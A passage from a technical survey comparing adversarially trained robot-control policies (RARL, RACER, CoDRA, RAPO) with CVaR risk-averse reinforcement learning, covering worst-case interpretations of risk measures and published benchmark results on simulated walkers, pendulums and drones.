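| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 |

Adversarial training lowered the return by at most about 1 per cent here and raised it by 7 or 8 per cent on two tasks. TRPO aims to maximise this same return, so it must have learned imperfectly. The adversary's pushes probably helped by making the robot try more varied movements.

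A later test with numerical results is less favourable to RARL. In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained controllers to balance a pole on a cart and then changed the masses of both. With the worst combination of masses, the average cost was 21.9 for RARL and 19.4 for the same kind of controller trained without an adversary, a small difference given how much the results varied between runs. A controller trained with random masses had an average cost of 11.8. It had an advantage, because its training varied the same masses as the test, over a range that covered all the test values.

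### When the adversary is too strong

Suppose a robot is least stable during one tenth of each stride, and a hard push topples it only then. Outside the simulator, such a push comes once in a hundred strides, at a random moment, so the robot falls about once in a thousand strides. An adversary that can push equally hard learns to push during that tenth and topples the robot in every stride. A policy trained against this adversary learns to shuffle, although striding would nearly always be safe outside the simulator.

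Conservatism arises in RARL because the force limit restricts how hard the adversary can push, but not when or how often. The limit therefore does not correspond to any particular probability of falling. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a helicopter whose adversary can change the physics to impossible values. The controller then gives up performance in real conditions to prepare for ones that cannot occur.

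With a still higher limit, no gait keeps the robot upright. It lies on the ground and earns almost no reward whatever it does, so training has no better behaviour to reinforce. CVaR agents had a similar problem on Risky Ant because their training ignored their few good attempts, but under a strong adversary good attempts hardly occur. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plots 50,000 states from the adversarial training of a simulated walker. In many of them, the walker had a low torso, a strong tilt and almost no forward speed.

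Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that when a machine is hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. The adversary can therefore get ahead early and stay ahead, which they warn can even make the policy less robust.

*On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) studied linear-quadratic systems, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the forces, and the cost is quadratic. Updating each side greedily in turn can easily destabilise even these simple systems, so neural networks are not the only cause of RARL's instability.

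### A new adversary for a finished policy

A policy may do well against the adversary it trained with but badly against another. The strictest test is to freeze the trained policy and train a new adversary solely to lower the policy's return. Dong and colleagues did this with ten random seeds for each policy. The table gives normalised returns for policies trained with TRPO.

| Robot | Adversaries in training | No disturbance | Noisy actions | New adversary |
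|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | none | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| | one (RARL) | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| | herd of ten | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Half-Cheetah | none | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| | one (RARL) | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| | herd of ten | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Walker2d | none | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| | one (RARL) | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| | herd of ten | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

On Half-Cheetah, noise did not reduce the RARL policy's return, but a new adversary reduced it to 0.19, hardly better than the policy trained without an adversary. With PPO in place of TRPO, RARL did much better on Hopper, scoring 0.88 against a new adversary, compared with 0.65 for ordinary PPO. On Half-Cheetah, it still scored only 0.24.

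The paper's own method, the herd, keeps ten adversaries, and the robot trains on its average return against the three that currently lower that return the most. Only those three learn in each round. When all ten learned, the result on Hopper under a new adversary fell from 0.84 to 0.63.

Dong and colleagues average over three adversaries to make the robot less pessimistic than it would be against the single worst one. Averaging reduces pessimism only if the adversaries have learned different and imperfect attacks. If they were perfectly trained, each could do as much damage as the worst, so the average would equal the worst case.

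Even a newly trained adversary may miss the policy's worst weakness, so the measured return is an upper bound on the worst-case return. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, examined adversaries that falsify a robot's observations instead of pushing it. They found that the training settings that produced the strongest attacker against one agent often produced a weak one against another, so they trained 2,328 attackers per agent, compared with 30 to 200 in earlier studies. If the same holds for adversaries that apply forces, training them with ten seeds but only one group of settings can make some policies look more robust than they are.

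### RACER: sparing an unstable robot

Wu and colleagues change what the adversary wants. Their method, RACER, shares its name with the driving method mentioned earlier but is unrelated to it. In each step the adversary receives

−(r + R(s))

where R(s) measures how close the robot is to losing control. For the walker, it is a weighted sum of how far the torso is below a set height, how far the body leans, and how far the speed exceeds 2.

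Suppose the robot earns 1 per step on its feet and 0 on the ground. In RARL, the adversary receives −1 when the robot stands and 0 when it is down, so it keeps the robot down. If R is 2 on the ground and 0 otherwise, the adversary receives −2 when the robot is down and does better by letting it stand, for −1. If R is only 0.5 on the ground, the adversary receives −0.5 there and still does better by keeping the robot down. The weights in R determine whether the adversary attacks or protects the robot, and RACER adjusts them during training. The game is no longer zero-sum, so its solution is not a worst case. The speed term is also odd in a running task, because it gives the adversary another reason to slow the robot.

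On the running task, weakening the attacks in dangerous states gave higher returns and less variation between runs than not adjusting them for danger. Strengthening the attacks in those states gave the worst results. This supports the explanation that a robot learns little from being pushed when it is already unstable.

RACER also addresses the twin critics of soft actor-critic. Adversarial pushes make the two critics disagree more, and taking the lower estimate then makes the targets too low. The method adds a penalty for disagreement to the critics' loss:

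λ (q₁ − q₂)² / 4S

where q₁ and q₂ are the two estimates, S is their average size and λ is 0.0001. As printed, the penalty is far too weak to matter. With estimates of 100 and 80 and S = 90, it moves each estimate towards the other by about 0.000006. The experiments fit this calculation. On the running task, the average score over changed physics was 214 at λ = 0, 264 at 0.0001 and 205 at 0.001, with a standard deviation of about 50 between runs, so the differences may well be chance.

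The final test trained a new adversary against each frozen policy.

| Method | Walker | Hopper | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 |

RACER had the higher average on all three robots, but no lead exceeded two standard errors with five training runs per method. The researchers did not train an adversary against ordinary soft actor-critic, so the test does not show how much either method gained from adversarial training.

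### CoDRA: making force expensive

The cost-to-disturbance ratio method (CoDRA) of Lee and Lee makes the adversary pay for its pushes. The controller tries to lower, and the adversary to raise, the ratio

accumulated cost / accumulated squared force

Doubling every force quadruples the denominator, so the adversary benefits only if the cost more than quadruples. The controller's update points in the same direction as in RARL, and only the adversary's incentive changes.

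The ratio is a poor definition of the worst case, however. The pendulums start slightly off balance, so the cost is positive even without a push. As the force shrinks to zero, the ratio grows without limit, and an adversary that maximised it exactly would barely push. The program keeps its updates finite by adding 1 to the denominators, but this constant also influences how much force is worthwhile. It therefore acts partly as a trade-off parameter, although Lee and Lee describe their method as free of one. They do not report how strong the learned forces were, so the controller may simply have benefited from a gentler adversary.

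The main test used a double pendulum (two linked poles on a cart), with 20 training runs per method. During training, the adversaries could push with a force of up to 5. In the test, a constant sideways force replaced them.

| Constant force | CoDRA, average cost | Best other method, average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
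| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |

The pendulum fell in 8 per cent of CoDRA's episodes at a force of 4 and in 78 per cent at a force of 6. CoDRA also had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations of changed masses. The exception was a heavy upper pole on a light lower one, where only RARL did worse than CoDRA.

The "random forces" method trained the controller under random pushes, with no adversary. It had a lower cost than RARL at test forces up to 2 and in eight of the nine mass combinations. On this task, RARL's learned adversary therefore helped more than random pushes mainly when the test force was strong.

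CoDRA had no clear advantage on the single pendulum. Its cost was 1.91 without a force and 34.1 at a force of 6, compared with 0.59 and 28.5 for RARL, and neither difference is significant. Lee and Lee suggest that restraining the adversary helps most on tasks like the double pendulum, where an unrestrained adversary could cause a fall that ends the episode. The training schedules also differed. RARL alternated between the two policies in blocks of ten episodes, while CoDRA trained both throughout.

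### RAPO: limiting the change in probabilities

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, argue that an adversary which searches for attacks can miss some weaknesses and exaggerate others. Their method, RAPO, has no policy that pushes the robot. It assumes that the probabilities of the next states may differ from the simulator's by a limited amount, ε, and computes the lowest mean value possible within that limit. The amount is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. The lowest mean is

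max over η of { −(1/η) log E[exp(−ηV(s′))] − ε/η }

where V(s′) is the value of the next state and E averages over the simulator's probabilities. The number η, which the paper calls a temperature, determines how strongly the calculation favours bad outcomes. It multiplies the probability of each next state by exp(−ηV(s′)) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the next state is a fall, worth 0, with probability 0.1, and otherwise a safe state, worth 100, so the mean value is 90. With a divergence limit of ε = 0.1, the best η is 0.011, the probability of a fall rises to 0.257, and the mean drops to 74.3. Unlike a force limit, the divergence limit therefore has a direct meaning in terms of probability.

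RAPO trains a network to predict η, to avoid searching for it at every step. The printed loss trains this network to minimize the expression in braces, although the formula requires the maximum. A later step corrects the prediction by searching for an η that satisfies the limit. If this step always finds the best η, it fixes the mistake but repeats the search that the network was meant to avoid.

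An ordinary simulator gives only one next state, so there are no probabilities to change. RAPO therefore draws next states from a collection of simulators with different physics. It also selects simulators more often if the critic predicts low returns in them, within a second divergence limit. Changing the probabilities cannot add an outcome that none of the simulators produces, so the guarantee does not extend to physics outside the collection.

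The experiments also tested conditions outside the training range. On Walker2d, Kim and Sreenath separately scaled the mass, inertia, friction and motor torque from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal, while training covered 0.8 to 1.2. RAPO's returns were close to PPO's within the training range and higher outside it, where RARL was unstable. In another simulation, a quadrotor drone carried a load on a cable along a set path. The changed conditions included a 0.5-kilogram load and a one-metre cable, both twice the largest values in training, and stronger random forces.

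| Method | Error, training conditions | Error, changed conditions | Crashes, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with random physics | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

RARL crashed less often than PPO but more often than PPO with random physics. The errors exclude flights that crashed, which makes the methods that crashed often look better than they were. The paper reports 20 flights per method, but it also reports a crash rate of 12 per cent, which is impossible with 20 flights. If each method did fly 20 times, RAPO's lack of crashes is still compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 14 per cent.

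### Force limits, penalties and curricula

An engineer who trains a policy against an adversary can adjust the adversary's force limit, the penalty on the force it applies, and how quickly its disturbances become harmful during training.

The force limit caps the disturbance on the robot and has to be set separately for each machine. Wu and colleagues used a limit of 1 for their legged robots but 0.005 for a cart-pole system, because sensitive systems can collapse under larger forces.

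A penalty sets how much damage a push must do to be worthwhile for the adversary. Suppose the adversary in a linear-quadratic system adds a push w to a state x, and maximizes the future cost 2(x + w)² minus a penalty cw². Its best push is 2x at c = 3 and 20x at c = 2.1. At c = 2 or below, a larger push is always better for any x other than zero, so a small change in the penalty can turn a useful adversary into an overwhelming one. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) states the general condition under which the adversary may supply arbitrarily large disturbances.

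A curriculum controls when the robot meets a strong adversary. One version, curriculum adversarial training, raises the adversary's strength on a fixed schedule. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) introduces QARL, which instead changes how well the adversary chooses its pushes. QARL gives the adversary an entropy bonus, as in soft actor-critic, and gradually reduces the entropy temperature. In Wu and colleagues' settings, the average temperature was to fall from 0.05 to 0.001. If one of two pushes is better for the adversary by 0.05, the adversary chooses it 73 per cent of the time at the first temperature and practically always at the second. Against newly trained adversaries, QARL scored 254 on the walker and 145 on the hopper, both slightly worse than RARL, and 293 on the cheetah, slightly better than RARL.

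## Which disturbances a tail average protects against

The adversary in RARL lowers the robot's return by applying forces to it. CVaR can also be written as the expected return under a hypothetical adversary, which changes the probability of each outcome instead. The limits on what this adversary can change determine which disturbances a risk-averse actor learns to handle.

### CVaR as a worst case

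Let the adversary multiply the probability of every outcome by a factor ξ. The new probabilities must still add up to 1, so the average factor is 1, and no factor may exceed 1/α. The lowest mean return within these limits is the CVaR:

CVaR_α[Z] = min over ξ of E[ξZ], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

This is the dual form of CVaR, and the set of allowed factors is its risk envelope. Godbout and Durand call 1/α the perturbation budget.

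The two sides are equal because moving probability from a better outcome to a worse one lowers the mean. The adversary therefore does best by raising the probability of the worst outcome to its limit, then that of the next worst, and so on, until all the probability is on the worst fraction α of outcomes. For the long stride, with ten equally likely returns and α = 0.25, the limit is 0.4 per outcome. The adversary puts 0.4 on −20, 0.4 on 20 and the remaining 0.2 on 60, which gives the CVaR of 12.

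Suppose a robot falls in 1 per cent of its training episodes, and its return is 0 when it falls and 100 otherwise. Its mean return is 99. At α = 0.05, the adversary can make falls 20 times as frequent, so the agent plans as if it fell in 20 per cent of episodes and had a mean return of 80.

The dual form also guarantees that if no outcome is more than 20 times as frequent in the real world as in training, the same policy's mean return there is at least its training CVaR at 0.05. The guarantee applies if the robot falls in 15 per cent of real walks and averages 85, but not if it falls in 30 per cent and averages 70. If the robot never falls in training, the adversary has no falls to make more frequent, so the agent doesn't plan for falls at any α.

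### Which distortion measures give the same protection

A distortion risk measure has a guarantee of this kind if its weighting function g is concave. The adversary may then change the probability of any set of outcomes from p to at most g(p). For CVaR, this limit is p/α, capped at 1. To do the most damage, the adversary assigns probability g(0.1) to the worst tenth of outcomes, g(0.2) − g(0.1) to the next tenth, and so on. These are the weights of the distorted average. Because g is concave, no tenth receives more than the next-worse tenth, so no other set of outcomes exceeds its limit.

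The mathematical literature expresses this through coherence. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, call a measure of losses coherent if it has four properties. A larger loss never counts as less risky, a fixed extra loss adds exactly that amount, doubling every loss doubles the risk, and two losses together are never riskier than the sum of their separate risks. A distortion measure is coherent if and only if g is concave, a result that *Systemic Risk* (2019) credits to Wirch and Hardy in 2001. A measure is also coherent if and only if it has a risk envelope, as *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) recalls. (Bäuerle and Glauner apply g to the chance of exceeding a loss. A loss is a negative return, so this is the same g as here.)

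For the robot that falls in 1 per cent of episodes, the measures lead to very different plans.

| Measure | g concave? | Fall rate assumed in planning | Planned return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | 1% | 99 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | yes | 20% | 80 |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | yes | 100% | 0 |
| Wang, λ = 0.8 | yes | 6.3% | 93.7 |
| CPW, 0.71, as in DSAC | no | 3.6% | 96.4 |
| CPW, 0.71, as in IQN | no | 0.16% | 99.8 |
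| Value at risk, α = 0.05 | no | 0% | 100 |

Wang's measure multiplies the probability of a bad outcome by a factor that grows without limit as the outcome becomes rarer. The factor is 6 for a fall that happens once in a hundred episodes, 11 for one in a thousand and 26 for one in a hundred thousand. CVaR at 0.05 multiplies each of these probabilities by 20.

In its DSAC form, CPW, the curve from prospect theory, raises the weight on rare falls. It also raises the weight on rare successes, which no adversary would do. An action that returns 100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing has a mean of 10, but this form of CPW values it at 21. The agent can therefore choose an action whose true mean is below its planned value, even in an unchanged simulator. The IQN version gives rare falls less weight than their true probability. Value at risk ignores falls until they make up 5 per cent of episodes.

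### One budget for the whole episode

A robot's designer rarely thinks in terms of whole outcomes. An error in the simulator usually affects single steps, for instance by making each slip too unlikely. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, connect the two. Their adversary multiplies the probability of moving from one state to the next by a factor δ, which can differ from step to step. Along every possible trajectory, the sequence of states in an episode, the product of the factors must stay within a budget η:

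δ₁ · δ₂ · … · δ_T ≤ η

Chow and colleagues prove that the worst mean this adversary can produce is the static CVaR at α = 1/η. They work with costs, so their adversary raises the mean cost. The proof uses the fact that a trajectory's probability is the product of its step probabilities. Multiplying each step's probability by its factor therefore multiplies the trajectory's probability by δ₁ · δ₂ · … · δ_T, which takes the place of ξ in the dual form. At α = 0.1, the adversary can make one slip ten times as likely, or each of two slips about 3.2 times as likely.

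The printed result needs a qualification, because its factors depend only on the current state and the next one, whereas in the proof the adversary can choose a factor for each whole trajectory. The difference matters in the coin toss described earlier, where the agent loses 10 or nothing, arrives in the same state either way, and then takes a gamble for 0 or 4. At α = 0.75, the CVaR is −5.33. The adversary reaches it by raising the chance of losing the toss to two thirds, leaving the gamble fair after a loss, and making the gamble always return 0 after a toss that loses nothing. An adversary that sees only the current state cannot treat the two cases differently, and the lowest mean it can reach is −4.67. The equivalence therefore requires an adversary that remembers what has happened, though in this example it only needs to remember how much of its budget is left.

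The same paper contains the 2015 algorithm that carries α in the state and can return the wrong policy. The algorithm fails in the search for the best policy, but the equivalence between CVaR and a worst case still holds for any given policy.

Chow and colleagues also tested policies on maps that had changed since training. A simulated vehicle crossed a grid with 80 obstacles, and 5 per cent of its moves went to a random neighbouring cell. For the test, they shifted each obstacle by one cell with probability 0.5. Over 400 runs, the risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times and the policy with α = 0.11 failed only 5 times, and the latter's successful routes cost only 4 per cent more. The runs used only 20 different maps, so many of the failures probably come from a few of them.

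The theorem does not fully explain this result. If an obstacle moves into a cell that was free in training, a crash in that cell had probability zero during training, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. The cautious policy probably succeeded because it had learned to keep some distance from obstacles. That distance protects the vehicle both when it slips sideways by one cell, as it could in training, and when an obstacle moves one cell towards it, as could happen in the test.

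### A new budget at every step

Nested CVaR, which applies CVaR at each step to the value of the next, gives the adversary a full budget at every step. At α = 0.1, the adversary can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to 10 over one step, 100 over two steps and 1,000 over three. Suppose a robot falls only if it slips three times in a row, and each slip has probability 0.1. The return is 0 if it falls and 100 otherwise.

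| Adversary | Probability of a fall | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 99.9 |
| One budget of 10 for the episode | 1% | 99 |
| A budget of 10 at every step | 100% | 0 |

A small per-step allowance compounds over a long episode. With α = 0.99 at every step, the adversary can multiply the probability of a 500-step trajectory by up to about 150.

In a robust Markov decision process, the agent maximises its mean return under the worst transition probabilities from a given set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains that applying a coherent risk measure at every step amounts to solving such a problem with an "sa-rectangular" set, in which the adversary can choose the worst probabilities for each state and action independently. Rectangular sets allow an ordinary Bellman equation. For general sets, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be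 computationally intractable.

Chow and colleagues prefer the single budget because it is much less conservative. That helps when bad luck comes in isolated events, but a robot that leaves the simulator often meets a change that affects every step. Suppose a robot slips on 1 per cent of steps in training and 2 per cent on the real floor. In episodes of 500 steps, it then averages 10 slips instead of 5. An episode with 11 slips is 14 times as likely on the real floor as in training, and one with 15 slips is more than 200 times as likely. An agent trained at α = 0.1 has a budget that covers only a tenfold increase in likelihood, although that setting looks very cautious. If every slip lowers the return, the budget does not cover the roughly 42 per cent of real episodes that have 11 slips or more.

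### Forces that never occur in training

A tail average differs from a learned disturbance adversary mainly in that it can only give more weight to outcomes the simulator already produces. Suppose the simulator applies random pushes of up to 5 newtons. No choice of α prepares the robot for a 10-newton push, whereas a RARL adversary with a 10-newton force limit can apply one in training. Pinto and colleagues also suggest giving the adversary "super-powers", such as the ability to suddenly change friction or mass, although their experiments use only forces.

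Training against a force adversary also misses some disturbances, because the adversary can push only where the engineers allow it. If a motor in the simulator occasionally cuts out, CVaR gives more weight to those episodes along with all the other bad ones, but an adversary that pushes the feet cannot make the motor fail more often.

The dual form also explains why CVaR equals the mean at every α when the simulator and policy are deterministic and the start is fixed. The only outcome has probability 1, so its factor must be 1. In *ACREL*, Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) train an agent against a learned adversary with the kind of budget Chow and colleagues describe. They therefore must assume random transitions, and their adversary can choose only among next states that were already possible. They write that other kinds of disturbance would also work in practice, but without the theoretical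 guarantee. Armengol Urpí and colleagues faced the same limit when they added random penalties to the deterministic MuJoCo robots.

With a learned model of the simulator, an agent can also prepare for events it has not encountered in the simulator. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) starts from the dual form but draws its bad episodes from a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into whole trajectories. The method steers this model towards low returns by weighting each trajectory by approximately exp(−c × return). Some of the resulting trajectories are rare in the simulator, and others come from regions the agent has not explored. The model extrapolates in those unexplored regions, so the trajectories it generates there may be physically impossible.

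### Where the randomness comes from

Since a tail average can only reweight what is random, its protection depends on the source of the randomness.

Many agents add noise to their own torques. Grand-Clément points out that a risk measure of the whole return covers this noise too, because it also changes the probabilities of the agent's actions. The adversary makes unlucky torques more frequent, so the agent learns to avoid postures in which a small torque error leads to a fall. This should help with imprecise motors. It also helps on a slippery floor if the safer postures happen to need less grip, but training doesn't ensure that they do.

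Static CVaR is evaluated over the whole episode before the starting position is known, so random starting positions affect it. An agent can raise it by improving the episodes that begin badly. Random starts have almost no effect on the risk considered by an actor that reapplies CVaR to the remaining return in each state, because Z(s,a) depends on the robot's current state and not on how it got there.

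Randomised physics comes closest to what a robot needs outside the simulator. Suppose the simulator draws the floor's friction once per episode, uniformly between 0.5 and 1.0, and lower friction always means a lower return. At α = 0.1, static CVaR is then the mean return on floors with friction between 0.50 and 0.55. Because one draw sets the friction for the whole episode, the adversary uses its budget on it only once. A budget of 10 can therefore cover a change that affects every step, which it could not do when each slip was a separate random event. It still does not cover a friction of 0.4, which is outside the sampled range.

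A critic that learns from single steps can miss most of this protection. Suppose each step gives a reward of 1 on a good floor and 0 on a slippery one, the two floors are equally common, and the state does not reveal which one the robot is on. If the floor stays the same for 100 steps, the undiscounted return is either 0 or 100, so the CVaR at 0.1 is 0. But the critic's target adds the reward from one step to a predicted return that averages over both floors, so the critic learns the return distribution for a floor that changes at random at every step. That distribution is close to a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and its CVaR at 0.1 is about 41. In practice, the robot's speed and posture partly reveal the floor, so the error is usually smaller. Giving the critic a memory of recent steps would help it tell the floors apart. But if the actor can also tell them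 apart, friction is no longer a risk, and the actor learns a suitable gait for each floor.

### Does a stronger adversary mean a lower percentile?

Pinto and colleagues present RARL as a way to optimise CVaR. A policy has a mean return under each possible version of the physics, and they aim to maximise the average of these means over the worst fraction α of versions. This differs from the CVaR of the return because chance events within each version are averaged out before the worst versions are selected. Instead of sampling many versions, they let an adversary apply forces, and write that RARL optimises for lower percentiles as the adversary becomes stronger.

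The claim is right about the direction, because an adversary with a higher force limit can still apply every weaker force. The worst-case mean can therefore only fall or stay the same, just as CVaR does when α falls. But a percentile requires a probability distribution over the possible physics, and RARL does not define one. Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues make this objection, calling RARL's CVaR objective informal because no one can say which α a given range of forces corresponds to.

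One can calculate an equivalent α in simple cases, but it changes with the task. Suppose a random force with standard deviation σ acts at each step, and the return falls in proportion to the sum of the forces. An adversary with a limit of 0.2σ pushes in the harmful direction at every step. Over 100 steps, its forces add up to 20σ. The random forces partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of 10σ, and the adversary does as much damage as CVaR at α = 0.06. Over 500 steps, the adversary's forces add up to 100σ and the random sum has a standard deviation of 22σ, so the same force limit corresponds to an α of about 0.00001.

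The equivalent α also depends on the policy. Suppose a fast gait falls in 1 per cent of episodes because of random gusts, and a slow gait falls in 1 per cent because a motor cuts out. An adversary that can reproduce the strongest gust at any time makes the fast gait fall in every episode, which corresponds to an α of 0.01 or less. If the slow gait withstands every such push, the adversary has no effect on it, which corresponds to α = 1. The same force limit can therefore correspond to different values of α, even within one robot's training.

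The objection of Godbout and colleagues is therefore correct, but it does not make RARL a worse method. An engineer may know the strongest push a robot has to survive but not how probable that push is, and then a force limit describes the problem better than α. Their own budget η corresponds exactly to α = 1/η, but the guarantee requires a program that can read and change the probabilities of the next states, and an ordinary physics simulator returns only one next state.

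### What a trained network delivers

The lower bound from the dual form applies to any policy, however badly it was trained, but using it requires the policy's CVaR. An engineer can estimate this by freezing the policy, running it many times, and averaging the worst twentieth of the returns. For the robot that falls in 1 per cent of episodes, 10,000 runs estimate the CVaR, which is 80, to within about 2. The CVaR is a lower bound on the robot's mean return under any change that makes no outcome more than 20 times as frequent.

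During training, the agent has to work with much rougher estimates. In 100 episodes of this robot, there is a 37 per cent chance of seeing no fall at all. Based on those episodes alone, the estimate of CVaR would be 100 with no falls, 80 with one and 60 with two. The factor of 20 that makes the agent cautious also makes this estimate about 20 times as noisy as that of the mean. A critic can combine evidence from similar states, but it may also smooth out a rare fall.

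Finding the best policy is harder still. Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues prove that if the agent and the adversary are both within ε of their best possible results, the policy's CVaR is at most ε below the best one. Their proof that training brings both within ε assumes smooth, convex rewards and transitions, and they acknowledge that the convexity assumption is restrictive. The actors in the earlier sections, which reapply CVaR in every state, are not trained to maximize static CVaR.

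Trained agents have also been robust in ways that the dual form does not predict. For example, the risk-averse agents of Singh and colleagues performed better with noisy motors, although their training was deterministic.

Armengol Urpí and colleagues use the dual form to explain why O-RAAC, their offline agent, often had a high mean return as well as a high CVaR. They argue that an agent that maximises a pessimistic estimate of the mean should do well when its behaviour differs from the recorded behaviour. On expert recordings of Hopper, O-RAAC had a mean return of 1,385, compared with 783 for its risk-neutral version. But the risk envelope contains only reweighted outcomes of the agent's own policy, so it does not cover a critic's mistakes about actions missing from the record. As with the medium recordings, longer episodes are enough to explain the higher mean, since O-RAAC stayed upright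 for 494 steps on average and the risk-neutral version for 268.

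## Direct comparisons and combined methods

No published study appears to have trained a distributional CVaR actor-critic and a RARL policy on the same task and tested both on the same grid of changed masses and frictions. Enders, Harrison and Schiffer (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts*, note that most work on risk-sensitive agents compares them only with their risk-neutral counterparts. Papers on disturbance adversaries usually compare their policies with ones trained by ordinary PPO or TRPO, or with random forces, random physics or other adversaries. A few studies come closer to a direct comparison, and several methods combine a risk measure with an adversary.

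### The nearest comparisons

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, collected 17 robust methods in one library and ran tests under 273 disturbed conditions. The library includes PPO and TRPO versions of RARL, but no actor-critic that learns a return distribution and maximises its CVaR. The closest method is RAMU, which generates five altered versions of each next state and applies Wang's measure to their values. RAMU therefore measures uncertainty about the dynamics, not the spread of returns. The researchers ran RAMU only on a Unitree G1 humanoid and on a robot arm that opens a drawer, and they did not run RARL on either.

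Chen and colleagues scaled gravity, body shape and motor strength by factors between 0.6 and 1.4 for the simulated Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Averaged over all tasks, robust methods scored 10.3 points more than standard ones under the mildest changes and 5.1 points more under the most severe, on a scale where 100 is the score of an expert or another reference. These averages pool 14 methods, eight of which learn from recorded data.

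The online methods that disturb the simulator during training scored on average 6.6 points higher than their base algorithms. The average covers two pairs, apparently RARL against PPO and soft actor-critic with random physics against soft actor-critic without it, so it does not isolate the adversary's contribution. The agent with random physics trained with variations in the same three quantities that the test changed, though only within 10 per cent of their normal values. All these scores are mean returns, so they do not measure performance in the worst episodes.

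Foffano and colleagues tested a CVaR method, CPPO, and a worst-case method, M2TD3, on the same changed physics. CPPO adds a constraint on the CVaR of returns to PPO and has no distributional critic. M2TD3 maximises the return under the worst physics in a given range and uses no force adversary. The paper's own method, AD-RRL, extends the diffusion method PolyGRAD and trains on bad episodes generated by a diffusion model. The table gives the returns under unchanged physics and the training time on Hopper.

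| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-RRL | 3,280 | 4,126 | 4,358 | 92 hours |
| PolyGRAD | 3,347 | 3,879 | 3,489 | 62 hours |
| M2TD3 | 362 | 3,117 | 2,948 | 2 hours |
| CPPO | 2,596 | 2,173 | 2,164 | 30 minutes |
| PPO | 2,999 | 2,408 | 1,894 | 30 minutes |

M2TD3 hardly learned to hop, so its results on Hopper with changed mass or friction are weak evidence about worst-case training. On the other two robots it scored higher than CPPO, but it builds on a different base algorithm and trains on a range of physical parameters, while CPPO trains only on their standard values. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of CVaR.

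Enders and colleagues compared risk-averse training with two other ways to make a policy robust, using a grid world modelled on logistics problems. Their agent maximises the entropic risk measure, (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], where R is the return and a negative β makes the agent risk-averse. It performed better than a risk-neutral soft actor-critic when conditions changed, and no worse under the training conditions. Altering the training data also worked well, but the researchers consider it less widely applicable.

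The agent with a larger entropy bonus was more robust than the risk-sensitive agent but had a lower return in training conditions. The risk-sensitive agent had the higher total score if training conditions received at least 37 per cent of the weight. Its lead in training conditions was therefore about 1.7 times its deficit in changed conditions. The study used discrete actions and no adversary.

### Risk-averse RARL: disagreement between critics

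In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) trained a driver and an adversary on a simulated racetrack. Both chose from nine combinations of steering and acceleration. After every ten steps by the driver, the adversary took over the controls for one step, rather than pushing the car. It joined only after 550,000 training steps, because a driver that faced it from the start never earned any reward.

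Each player has a network with ten outputs, or heads, that estimate the same action values from different samples of the experience. The driver prefers actions with a high

Q(s,a) − λ Var[Q₁(s,a), …, Q₁₀(s,a)]

with λ = 0.1, while the adversary adds the variance to its own value and so seeks out actions on which its heads disagree. If five of the driver's heads estimate 0 for an action and five estimate −2, the variance is 1 and the action loses 0.1 in value.

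This variance measures disagreement between critics, not the randomness of returns. Suppose an action leads to a crash with a return of −2.5 half the time and a return of 0 otherwise. With enough data, all ten heads converge to −1.25 and the penalty disappears, even though the action is no less dangerous.

The experiment varied the training disturbance and the risk term separately. The figures are the average crash penalty per episode. A car that is damaged or stuck receives −2.5, so an average of −0.1 means one such penalty every 25 episodes.

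| Disturbance in training | Risk term | Undisturbed test | Random actions | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Random actions | no | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Random actions | yes | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
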